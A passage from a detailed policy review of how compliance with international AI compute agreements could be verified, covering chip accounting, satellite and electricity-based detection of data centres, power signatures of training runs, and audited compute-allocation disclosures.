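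They are closer to Plan A on this point than the difference in tone suggests. Kokotajlo's team also relies on a narrow supply chain and on sales records. The two sides disagree about how much the visibility of large sites adds and how many chips could escape both searches.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that are meant to establish both. Three are technological: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

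They also say that states will probably be able to get around the technological layers until those layers have been substantially researched and tested. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how effective they are. National intelligence also involves secret evidence that other countries can't easily check. For now, a government that wanted assurance from this scheme would have to depend on the three human layers, even though their effectiveness is the hardest to estimate.

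Harack and colleagues see a smaller but important role for outside monitoring. They think it has limited use for checking rules about computation, because governments can't reliably learn the details of what a rival's computers are doing. It can show a rival's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in power and computing, and make an incomplete declaration riskier. They also suggest a way to limit the problem of proving that no secret project exists. The world's supply of computing power is finite, so every chip that inspectors account for reduces the maximum size of such a project.

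They judge that states can't verify rules on what data centres compute today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes requires special equipment in each data centre and a neutral facility, checked by both sides, where software could examine confidential records without anyone seeing them.

Cankaya asks for even more detail in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. He expects that knowing a model's total training compute won't be enough to prevent covert development or use of AI. His example agreement would require developers to get models approved before using them and would forbid certain uses, such as fraud. Two models trained with the same compute can differ completely in whether they were approved and how they are used.

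He therefore wants devices on the network to record all the work the chips do. The owner would keep the records and give the other side only short codes that make any later change to the records detectable. The other side could later pick records at random to examine in a sealed environment. Guards and inspectors would have to check that nobody had bypassed the devices. Much of this would be unnecessary for a rule that only limits total compute, so his argument is strongest where an agreement also restricts what a model can do or how people use it.

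Equipment inside the building can still raise false alarms. If a code doesn't match its record, the cause could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but that a cheater could exploit a habit of excusing them. He expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it made three million checks a day, one false alarm per million would mean about three a day. He wants tests to establish the usual causes of error, and an agreed procedure for investigating any mismatches those causes don't explain.

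He wants any evasion to be either too small to matter or very likely to be caught. Plan A follows the same logic, although he would demand far more access to achieve this. He leaves open how large a secret project would have to be to matter and asks readers for help answering that question.

These writers agree, but they are less independent of one another than they appear. Scher also co-wrote the Harack paper, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that paper and Baker's. Cankaya works at the same institute as Scher and thanks both Scher and Baker for their comments. Their case against relying on outside signals is also based mostly on reasoning about what a determined state could do, rather than on attempts to hide a data centre from real analysts.

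### Confidence as a political bargain

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will settle the matter. He draws on the history of arms control, including the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need. He considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a compute threshold and allow monitoring of them. The agreement would let both countries keep developing AI while preventing them from surprising each other.

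To check a declared run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are training. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley notes that missile silos posed less of a problem because they are easy to see and to tell apart from civilian buildings. The problem is worse in biotechnology than in data centres, because the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may learn commercial secrets that have nothing to do with weapons.

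His central claim is that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose a government hands over fewer records because it fears what a rival could infer from them. The rival is then less sure that the government is complying. Better analysis may restore some of the rival's confidence, but it also lets the rival extract more secrets from the same records and from older ones it has stored. The government therefore becomes more reluctant to grant access, just as the rival asks for more. Opponents of the agreement then cite the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires even more intrusive monitoring.

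During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban could point out that a state might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces of a test. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be. Daley expects the same argument over compute thresholds. Measurements can narrow the range of reasonable positions, but a government still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

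Other writers also treat politics as the most important factor. Panda believes the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and warns against building a system around worst-case scenarios. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German-language article on AI weapons, cites the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. Under it, the United States and Russia agreed to inspections that covered only part of their nuclear arsenals.

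Harack and colleagues share much of this view, despite their interest in equipment. They say that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that the parties have to weigh certainty against cost, delay and security. Great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification system, partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States agreed to ban chemical weapons only after they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Harack and colleagues expect AI to be more like the chemical case if governments believe that a secret violation could endanger them.

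They also describe how the fear of exposure can mislead a monitor. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he worried that foreign governments would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than it appears, since a compliant government with other secrets to protect might also refuse.

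The loop Daley describes is plausible, but he supports it with historical analogies, not an example from AI. Some of the history is evidence against it. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War gave governments more room to agree and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

A monitoring device that revealed only the answer to the agreed question would also weaken the loop. Harack and Cankaya are trying to design such a device. Daley wants this property too, which he calls "filterability", and cites recent work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. But he regards it as conjecture that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Engineers could test this, which may eventually resolve part of his disagreement with the advocates of equipment.

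Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection reveals no additional secrets if a rival's satellites and spies have already revealed everything it would. Daley would probably reply that outside signals make other disclosures more revealing. An analyst might be able to work out a laboratory's development schedule by combining its sparse compliance reports with satellite images, electricity data and hiring records.

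Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. A government that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival warning. He agrees with the optimists that a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event, so it makes sense to monitor training compute for now. He doesn't expect that to last, because models can gain abilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run.

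NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons. The paper argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that states compete over the industrial inputs behind it: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to limits on AI in general, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a monitor could count chips, since chips are one of those inputs.

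### Four questions

Much of the disagreement is about four questions, the first of which is whether outsiders can find hidden sites. Kokotajlo's team has good reason for optimism if a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips in one place. But if the run can be split across twenty sites of 5,000 chips, a monitor has to find buildings that each use no more power than a small town.

Another question is whether outsiders can tell what a known site is doing. There is less disagreement about this, since even Plan A calls for on-site auditors, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal what a determined state's chips were doing. It is still uncertain whether electricity data and reported compute are good enough for less demanding purposes, such as catching a company that understates its training compute.

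Plan A and the proposals for chip tracking both depend on an accurate count of chips, which may not be possible. If the count could miss enough chips for a dangerous run, neither can rule out such a run, however carefully auditors watch the chips they know about.

Finally, how much assurance a rival needs depends on what the agreement is for. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a country's computing hardware, and ask how worried its rival should be about the other 20%. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, the uncovered share would be 200,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days at 40% utilisation.

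## Whether satellites and power data can find an undeclared data centre

In Harack and colleagues' example, 200,000 H100-equivalents could escape verification. If they were H100s, they would need about 260 megawatts (MW), since Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. Researchers without access to secret intelligence already find and measure data centres of that size using satellite images and public records. However, there appears to be no published test of these methods against an owner who tries to hide a data centre.

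### From bare ground to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch compiles the largest public database of AI data centres. Its researchers usually learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, rather than from satellite images. For instance, a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and the researchers knew that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Researchers sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's in an Ohio business park.

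Once analysts have a location, they date the construction. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a monitor has many chances to notice one. If it had an independent 10% chance each month, it would have an 85% chance of noticing the site within 18 months. However, part of that time goes on planning, when there is no construction to see.

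The analysts then have to tell a data centre from a warehouse or a factory. They look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Some data centres also have gas turbines, which analysts recognise by their round exhaust stacks. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These signs vary between countries. For example, substations in the United States usually stand in the open, but in China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) they are often inside a building.

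Permits can provide the first estimate of a data centre's power demand. American companies need air-quality permits for backup generators because these usually burn diesel, and the permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup capacity to run the whole site, so the total is often a good guide to peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use.

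The cooling equipment gives a second estimate. With images of 30 centimetres per pixel or better, analysts can count the cooling units and the fans on each. Epoch has used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates how much heat a unit can remove from a building, based on the unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

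The rest is arithmetic:

computing power (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total site power (MW) = computing power × peak overhead

number of chips = computing power / power per chip

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead covers the electricity for cooling and other services. Epoch sets it at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for most others. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the server and the network.

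The last step requires the type of chip, which overhead images can't show. If the company hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's recent purchases, and a wrong guess can change the compute estimate more than an error in the power estimate would. Epoch gives OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW of computing power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,240 per megawatt. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives a site in Inner Mongolia 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 560 per megawatt, assuming it uses Huawei chips. With Abilene's mix of chips, it would have about 273,000.

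### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The estimate for a 100 MW site would therefore usually fall between about 71 and 140 MW. That is accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 10 MW one, but not to catch an owner who understates a site's capacity by a quarter.

The error could be larger where the cooling equipment is the only evidence. The same unit can remove more or less heat depending on how it is run, and a still photograph doesn't show how fast a fan is turning. TechSpot reports that capacity estimates can vary by up to a factor of two for this reason. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where its researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exact, and elsewhere their model gave between 77% and 118% of a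 reference value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted it to fit the reference data after earlier versions produced larger errors.

Using several sources reduces the risk of a bad mistake. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 GW. They noticed the error because that was far too much for a building of its size, but they might have missed a smaller error, say of 50%.

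### Ajman and Colossus

FAS compared satellite images of two sites with what companies and utilities had made public. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the UAE and said that work had begun, which a satellite image from the day before supports. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its timetable had also slipped. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April the date it gave for the first phase was December 2026.

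The images were therefore a better guide to progress than the press releases, but they are weaker evidence that an analyst could have discovered the project. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the only signs of development were two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst who didn't already know about the project would have had no reason to single out these yards from those at other building sites.

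Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was already running when FAS studied it. The images show three substations. The local utility had published the planned capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW substation, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility later announced a capacity that confirmed this. Epoch's cooling model gave a wide range for the site, 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The substations gave a more precise estimate, but it depended on information from the utility.

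Images also revealed that xAI had 35 gas turbines at Colossus by April 2025, a number it hadn't announced. According to FAS, the company had been offered permits for 15. Campaigners discovered the extra turbines by sending an aeroplane over the site to look. After public complaints, xAI began removing them, and an image from October shows 12 turbines. FAS says satellite images would have worked as well, but somebody would still have needed a reason to buy them and count the turbines.

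Neither study could show what was inside the buildings. FAS thinks photographs taken during construction might sometimes reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Once the roof is on, an analyst has little evidence apart from the machinery outside, some of which may belong to a neighbour.

### Searching a country

An analyst estimating the size of a known site can buy the sharpest images of that one place and check the result against permits and the owner's statements. Any error is usually only a fraction of the site's size. An analyst searching a country has to examine every place where a data centre might be, and a miss leaves the whole site out of the count.

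Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so buying images of the whole country once would cost around $144 million even at the lowest price. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay that price, but it would still have to examine the images and repeat the search often enough to catch new construction.

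Epoch's coverage might suggest that such a search can succeed. Epoch opened its database in November 2025, and when Koopmanschap and Barten used it, its sites held 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. By September 2026, the database covered 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI gives 46% for 3 December 2026, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 79%.

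These percentages measure how much of the compute estimated from chip sales appears in Epoch's database, not the probability of detecting a data centre. Most of the missing compute is probably not hidden. Epoch leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, concentrates on the United States, and says it may miss many sites below 100 MW. The percentages rose so quickly because researchers added sites that anybody could have looked up. Chips missing from the sales estimates aren't part of the total, so they don't count as missing from the database.

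The sites that Epoch AI has found are also the wrong sample for judging how well it would find concealed ones. They are large. The 99 it lists have a combined computing power of 15.7 GW, an average of about 160 MW. And nearly every way its researchers discover a site depends on somebody having talked about it. This is true in China as well, where VNET, the company behind the Inner Mongolian site, had described the campus as built for large language models. Even with that help, Epoch AI can only say that the chips there are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* uses "hidden" for sites like these, which are obscure but which nobody has tried to conceal.

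Commercial monitoring services have the same problem. SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* advertises that the company monitors over 95% of the data centre capacity listed by IIR, a firm that tracks industrial projects. That figure leaves out secret projects, because they would not be on IIR's list.

The only measured detection rate in this literature comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They think the cooling equipment explains the difference.

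| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A group of large towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, but it is only a lead, because 3% of a million small buildings is still 30,000. Many of those will have small rooftop towers that look different.

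Clymer's result is encouraging for sites above 10 MW, but a perfect score on a small sample doesn't prove the method is perfect. If the sample contained 20 large sites, for example, a program that detects 86% of such sites would have a 5% chance of recognising them all. A program that wrongly flagged even 1% of a million ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false leads, many times the number of data centres above 10 MW in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10 MW figure rests on a single study, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

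FAS is more sceptical, warning that even very large data centres may look too ordinary for analysts to identify unless they already know where they are. It considers automated detection still largely conceptual. This view and the more optimistic one could both be right, since recognising a data centre in a picture of one is easier than finding one in images of a whole country.

Whether an owner could deliberately hide a data centre is mostly a matter of opinion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that massive chillers are hard to hide. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, goes further, arguing that sites on the scale of the leading developers' cannot be hidden because they take up too much space and use too much power. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but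 that nobody can rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000.

Amazon's standard data centre shows that a large AI facility can be hard to recognise in satellite images, even when its owner isn't trying to deceive anyone. It has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A government that cared more about secrecy than cost might accept the lower density, but the building would still need a large electricity supply and would be visible in images during construction.

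All of this assumes that a violator needs a large site. But Rahman's 2026 modelling finds that a large training run could be spread across sites too small to notice from outside. Monitors would therefore need to rely less on satellites and more on chip records.

### Heat, electricity and people

Thermal images could show whether a building is in use. A data centre looks much the same in ordinary satellite photographs once construction ends, but a working one gives off heat through its roof, chillers and substation. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, a satellite that can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can tell independently when a data centre goes live. However, SatVu sells the images, gives no detection rates for this use, and is addressing investors who already know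 which building they have paid for.

Thermal images would probably be less useful in a search, because smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and an analyst would have to rule them out one by one. FAS regards thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Epoch's researchers sometimes use thermal video from drones to tell whether a site is operating and identify its equipment, but a government can close its airspace to drones.

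Electricity data have a similar weakness. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW, because demand from most commercial buildings falls at night, but it would notice many other customers for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, several times the size of the smallest data centre the monitor is looking for. Semiconductor factories, hospitals and university campuses can also produce a large, steady load.

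A regulator could check the list within its own country by asking each customer above 10 MW what the electricity is for. The utility has the records, and a company that lied would risk prosecution. A foreign government usually can't get the records without the other country's cooperation or stealing them. The site may also be off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power 100,000 H100s covertly, though they present this only as a possibility and don't cite a case. Gas turbines like those at Colossus would be harder to hide because analysts can see them from above.

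Electricity data are most useful when combined with images. Few small buildings have both a constant 10 MW load and a group of large cooling towers, though a cryptocurrency mine might.

Human sources have the best record of leading researchers to sites they didn't know about, if news reports and company announcements count. Epoch depends on such sources, and public complaints led xAI to remove turbines from Colossus. Scher and Thiergart think spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could be in use within a year. But no one has measured how often such sources reveal a secret data centre. Most of the people who talked about Epoch's sites had not promised to keep quiet. Small sites are again harder to find because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, they have fewer employees and attract less public attention.

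### A search with known answers

A blind search could replace much of this guesswork. A referee would choose a region and compile a complete list of its data centres from electricity accounts, tax records and building permits. Analysts would receive satellite images of the region, but no news reports, permits or company documents. They would have a fixed time to list the sites they suspected and their confidence in each. The referee would then count the hits, misses and false alarms for each size of site. In later rounds, the analysts could add thermal images and electricity data to show how much each helps.

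The test would need to be fairly large. To show with 95% confidence that the detection probability is above 90%, the analysts would have to find all 29 sites in a sample from a given size range, or at least 45 in a sample of 46. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, they would have to examine about 3,000 innocent buildings without flagging any.

A cheaper version would not need a referee. Analysts could search current images, submit a sealed list of suspected sites, and check it two years later against the data centres that companies had announced since. Old images, such as those of Ajman from before October 2024, would give faster results, as long as the analysts didn't already know the answers. This version would measure how well analysts can search without a tip-off, but it would again include only sites whose owners eventually made them public.

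Concealed sites are the hardest part of a test to arrange. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, a 10 MW data centre costs about $380 million, so building 29 of them would cost about $11 billion. A government could instead use classified data centres it already owns, with a referee who has the necessary security clearance. It could also pay owners of ordinary sites to disguise them, or put up buildings with the cooling equipment and electrical load of a data centre but no chips.

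The most useful result would be the gap between the detection rates for disguised and ordinary sites of the same size. If analysts found 95% of ordinary 100 MW sites and 90% of disguised ones, with few false alarms, that would be good evidence that large violations are too big to hide. If they found only 40% of the disguised ones, Epoch's success with publicised sites could not be used to judge what a government could hide.

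## Whether electricity use and reported compute show what a known data centre is doing

A data centre's electricity use limits how much computation its chips can have performed. To learn how much of that computation was training, a monitor needs either much finer measurements or the company's own records.

### From megawatts to FLOP

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server, network, cooling and everything else on the site. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) can therefore run about 71,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and together they perform about 2.4 × 10^24. If they all worked on one model, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 41 days.

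The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | FLOP per day | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, H100s, 40% utilisation | 2.4 × 10^24 | 41 |
| The site draws 71 MW | 1.7 × 10^24 | 58 |
| The site draws 140 MW | 3.4 × 10^24 | 29 |
| Huawei chips, as in Inner Mongolia | 1.6 × 10^24 | 63 |
| The mix of chips at Abilene | 3.5 × 10^24 | 28 |
| 30% utilisation | 1.8 × 10^24 | 55 |
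| 50% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^24 | 33 |

The two power figures reflect Epoch AI's error range for sites measured from images, a factor of 1.4 either way. The chip figures use Epoch's estimates for the two sites, with a fifth added for cooling and other services. If all the errors go in the same direction, reaching 10^26 FLOP could take as few as 16 days or as many as 118.

A monitor that can read the site's electricity meter doesn't have to estimate how much power the site uses, but the chip type and the utilisation are still uncertain. On H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh), however large the site is.

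If the 100 MW site ran at full power for 90 days, it would use 216 GWh. By the same conversion, its chips would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the Californian threshold. That wouldn't prove anyone had trained a model above the threshold, since the site would use about as much electricity if its chips served users or trained ten smaller models.

The true ceiling is about five times higher, because it assumes 100% utilisation and allows for 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is one reason why Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that total energy use limits computation only weakly if the operator is trying to mislead the monitor.

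Even a loose ceiling on compute can show that a small site did not do a large training run alone. If the site had used only 10 GWh, its H100s could have performed at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP. They could still have done part of a larger run, so the monitor has to add up the ceilings for all the sites that a developer might have used together.

### The rhythm of training

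Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how to adjust the model, exchange their results and update the parameters. In a large run, thousands of chips do this together, about once a second. Their power use is high while they calculate and falls by roughly 30% while they exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with each step. When a model serves users, requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing, so power use fluctuates irregularly.

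An ordinary electricity meter stores one reading every 15 minutes or every hour, which averages the beat away. Kimpson and colleagues used simulations to find out how often a meter would have to take readings to detect it. They generated five-minute power traces for a data centre in which one large training run took 90% of the chips' peak power and small jobs took the rest, and compared them with traces from the same data centre serving users. Their detector, adapted from methods used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves, can follow the beat as it speeds up and slows down.

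With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector recognised 96% to 100% of the training traces, as long as the meter took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

A test run every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results into a running test designed to keep the chance of a false alarm near 0.1%, however long monitoring continues. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the running test raised three false alarms.

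These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part uses published measurements, but nobody has tested it against data from whole facilities, which companies keep to themselves. Kimpson and colleagues built the serving part and haven't compared it with real measurements. The false-alarm rate could therefore be wrong. Some work other than training also has a beat. Servers that put a large batch of test questions through a model may repeat a similar cycle, and the power controls of one type of chip produce a beat every two or three seconds. An alarm shows that a large, synchronised job is running, but the job may not be training. The method could also miss training runs, because some companies install equipment that evens out their power use to protect the grid, and this could unintentionally remove the beat.

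A fast meter could be placed where the site connects to the grid, so nobody would have to enter the data centre. The monitor would still need the grid operator's cooperation and would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the meter. A rival government is therefore unlikely to get such readings without an agreement.

### Readings from individual chips

Measurements taken closer to the chips are more detailed, but they require access to the building or trust in the owner's equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy,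 without examples of the models it was tested on.

The update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise because the chip briefly draws less power. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be good enough. But somebody would have to fit the sensor inside the server, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the authorities would probably also need to keep watch on site.

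Chips also take readings of their own. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor was. None of them shows what model the chip is running or what data it is using. The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these, 867 were training, 352 serving and 185 other work, such as cryptocurrency mining.

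The software recognised 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 98.2%. Those figures include 421 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised, but the software had learned from examples of the same disguises. When it labelled a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, partly because about 62% of the runs in the test were training. With the same error rates, if hidden training made up 1% of a data centre's work, only about a quarter of the alarms would be right.

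These readings are in practice a form of self-reporting, though they can count as an outside signal because an owner could send them to a monitor abroad. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. Even advanced chips such as the H100 have no log that would reveal this. Rahman and Tajdari accept the problem and say their results apply to a data centre's owner only if new security features protect the readings, the connection to the monitor and the monitoring software.

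### Estimating the size of a run

Even with a perfect training detector, a regulator could not tell whether a run had passed 10^26 FLOP. Developers are free to train smaller models, so the regulator also needs to know the size of the run.

A small experiment in 2026 tried to estimate the FLOP used by a program without seeing its code. The researcher ran 88 imitation training jobs with different model sizes and settings, each ten times, on two Nvidia V100s, a chip introduced in 2017, and recorded the chips' power use, memory activity and the traffic between them. Software learned from two-thirds of the jobs how these readings related to FLOP, then estimated FLOP for the rest.

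The median error was 15.1% with all three kinds of reading and 12.9% with power alone, so adding the other two made the estimates slightly worse. A small neural network that used all the readings reduced the error to 10.4%.

Power is the easiest of the three to measure from outside, so it is encouraging that it was enough. However, the readings came from the chips' own sensors, and the software subtracted the power the chips used when idle. A meter for a whole building would also record the cooling and all other jobs. The researcher kept only jobs that used the chips at least 80% of the time, so the result may not apply to less efficient training. Half the estimates were also off by more than the median error of 10.4%.

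### Checking a developer's figure

The European Commission doesn't expect perfect accuracy from developers either. Its guidelines of July 2025 let a provider choose how to estimate its training compute, provided it believes the figure is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold, and still have met the standard. If the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24, a 30% error isn't enough to put the true figure over the threshold. The 30% is an allowance for honest error, so it can't be used to estimate how inaccurate a deliberately false report might be.

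A regulator can check a reported compute figure by comparing the hardware estimate with one based on the model and its training data. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s would take about 66 days to do this and consume about 35 GWh. If the developer says it used that many H100s and finished in 40 days, utilisation would have to have been about 66%, which is high enough to justify asking for an explanation.

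Most of these numbers still come from the developer. An outsider may be able to check the number of chips and the electricity use, but can rarely check the amount of training data.

Outside evidence is also better at exposing an exaggerated figure than an understated one. The 100 MW site in the earlier example used enough electricity for 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer reports one training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and says the chips otherwise served users, the electricity use is consistent with that report. To check it, the regulator would have to see how many questions the model had answered, or send an auditor to read the logs. Yet a developer who lies is more likely to understate the figure, because doing so avoids the rule.

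*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that it is also unclear which activities to count. Honest developers might differ, for example, on whether to include abandoned runs or the computation used to generate training data. Unless the regulator settles such questions first, an auditor can't tell a false figure from one that was counted differently.

### Compute allocation disclosures

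Two proposals published in November 2026 would extend reporting from individual training runs to everything a company does with its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, sees this as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development.

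*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how compute reporting might work. A company would log all its chip-hours, recording the type of chip, who used it and when. For research, the log would also include the code and datasets. For customers' requests, it would include the model, the number of tokens and, unless the company had agreed not to keep one, a transcript. Software and human reviewers would then separate work that could make AI more capable from work that could not.

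The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, 64% of compute goes to research that increases AI's capabilities, 21% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to software that checks for misuse, while 7% is idle. The 64% would include small experiments and data preparation as well as training runs, so an auditor would have to go back to the logs to find the size of any one run.

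Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as not increasing capabilities. The more compute a project used, the more likely it would be to appear in the sample. If 10% of the compute in this category was misclassified, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, compared with 26% if only 1% was. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake from the project's description.

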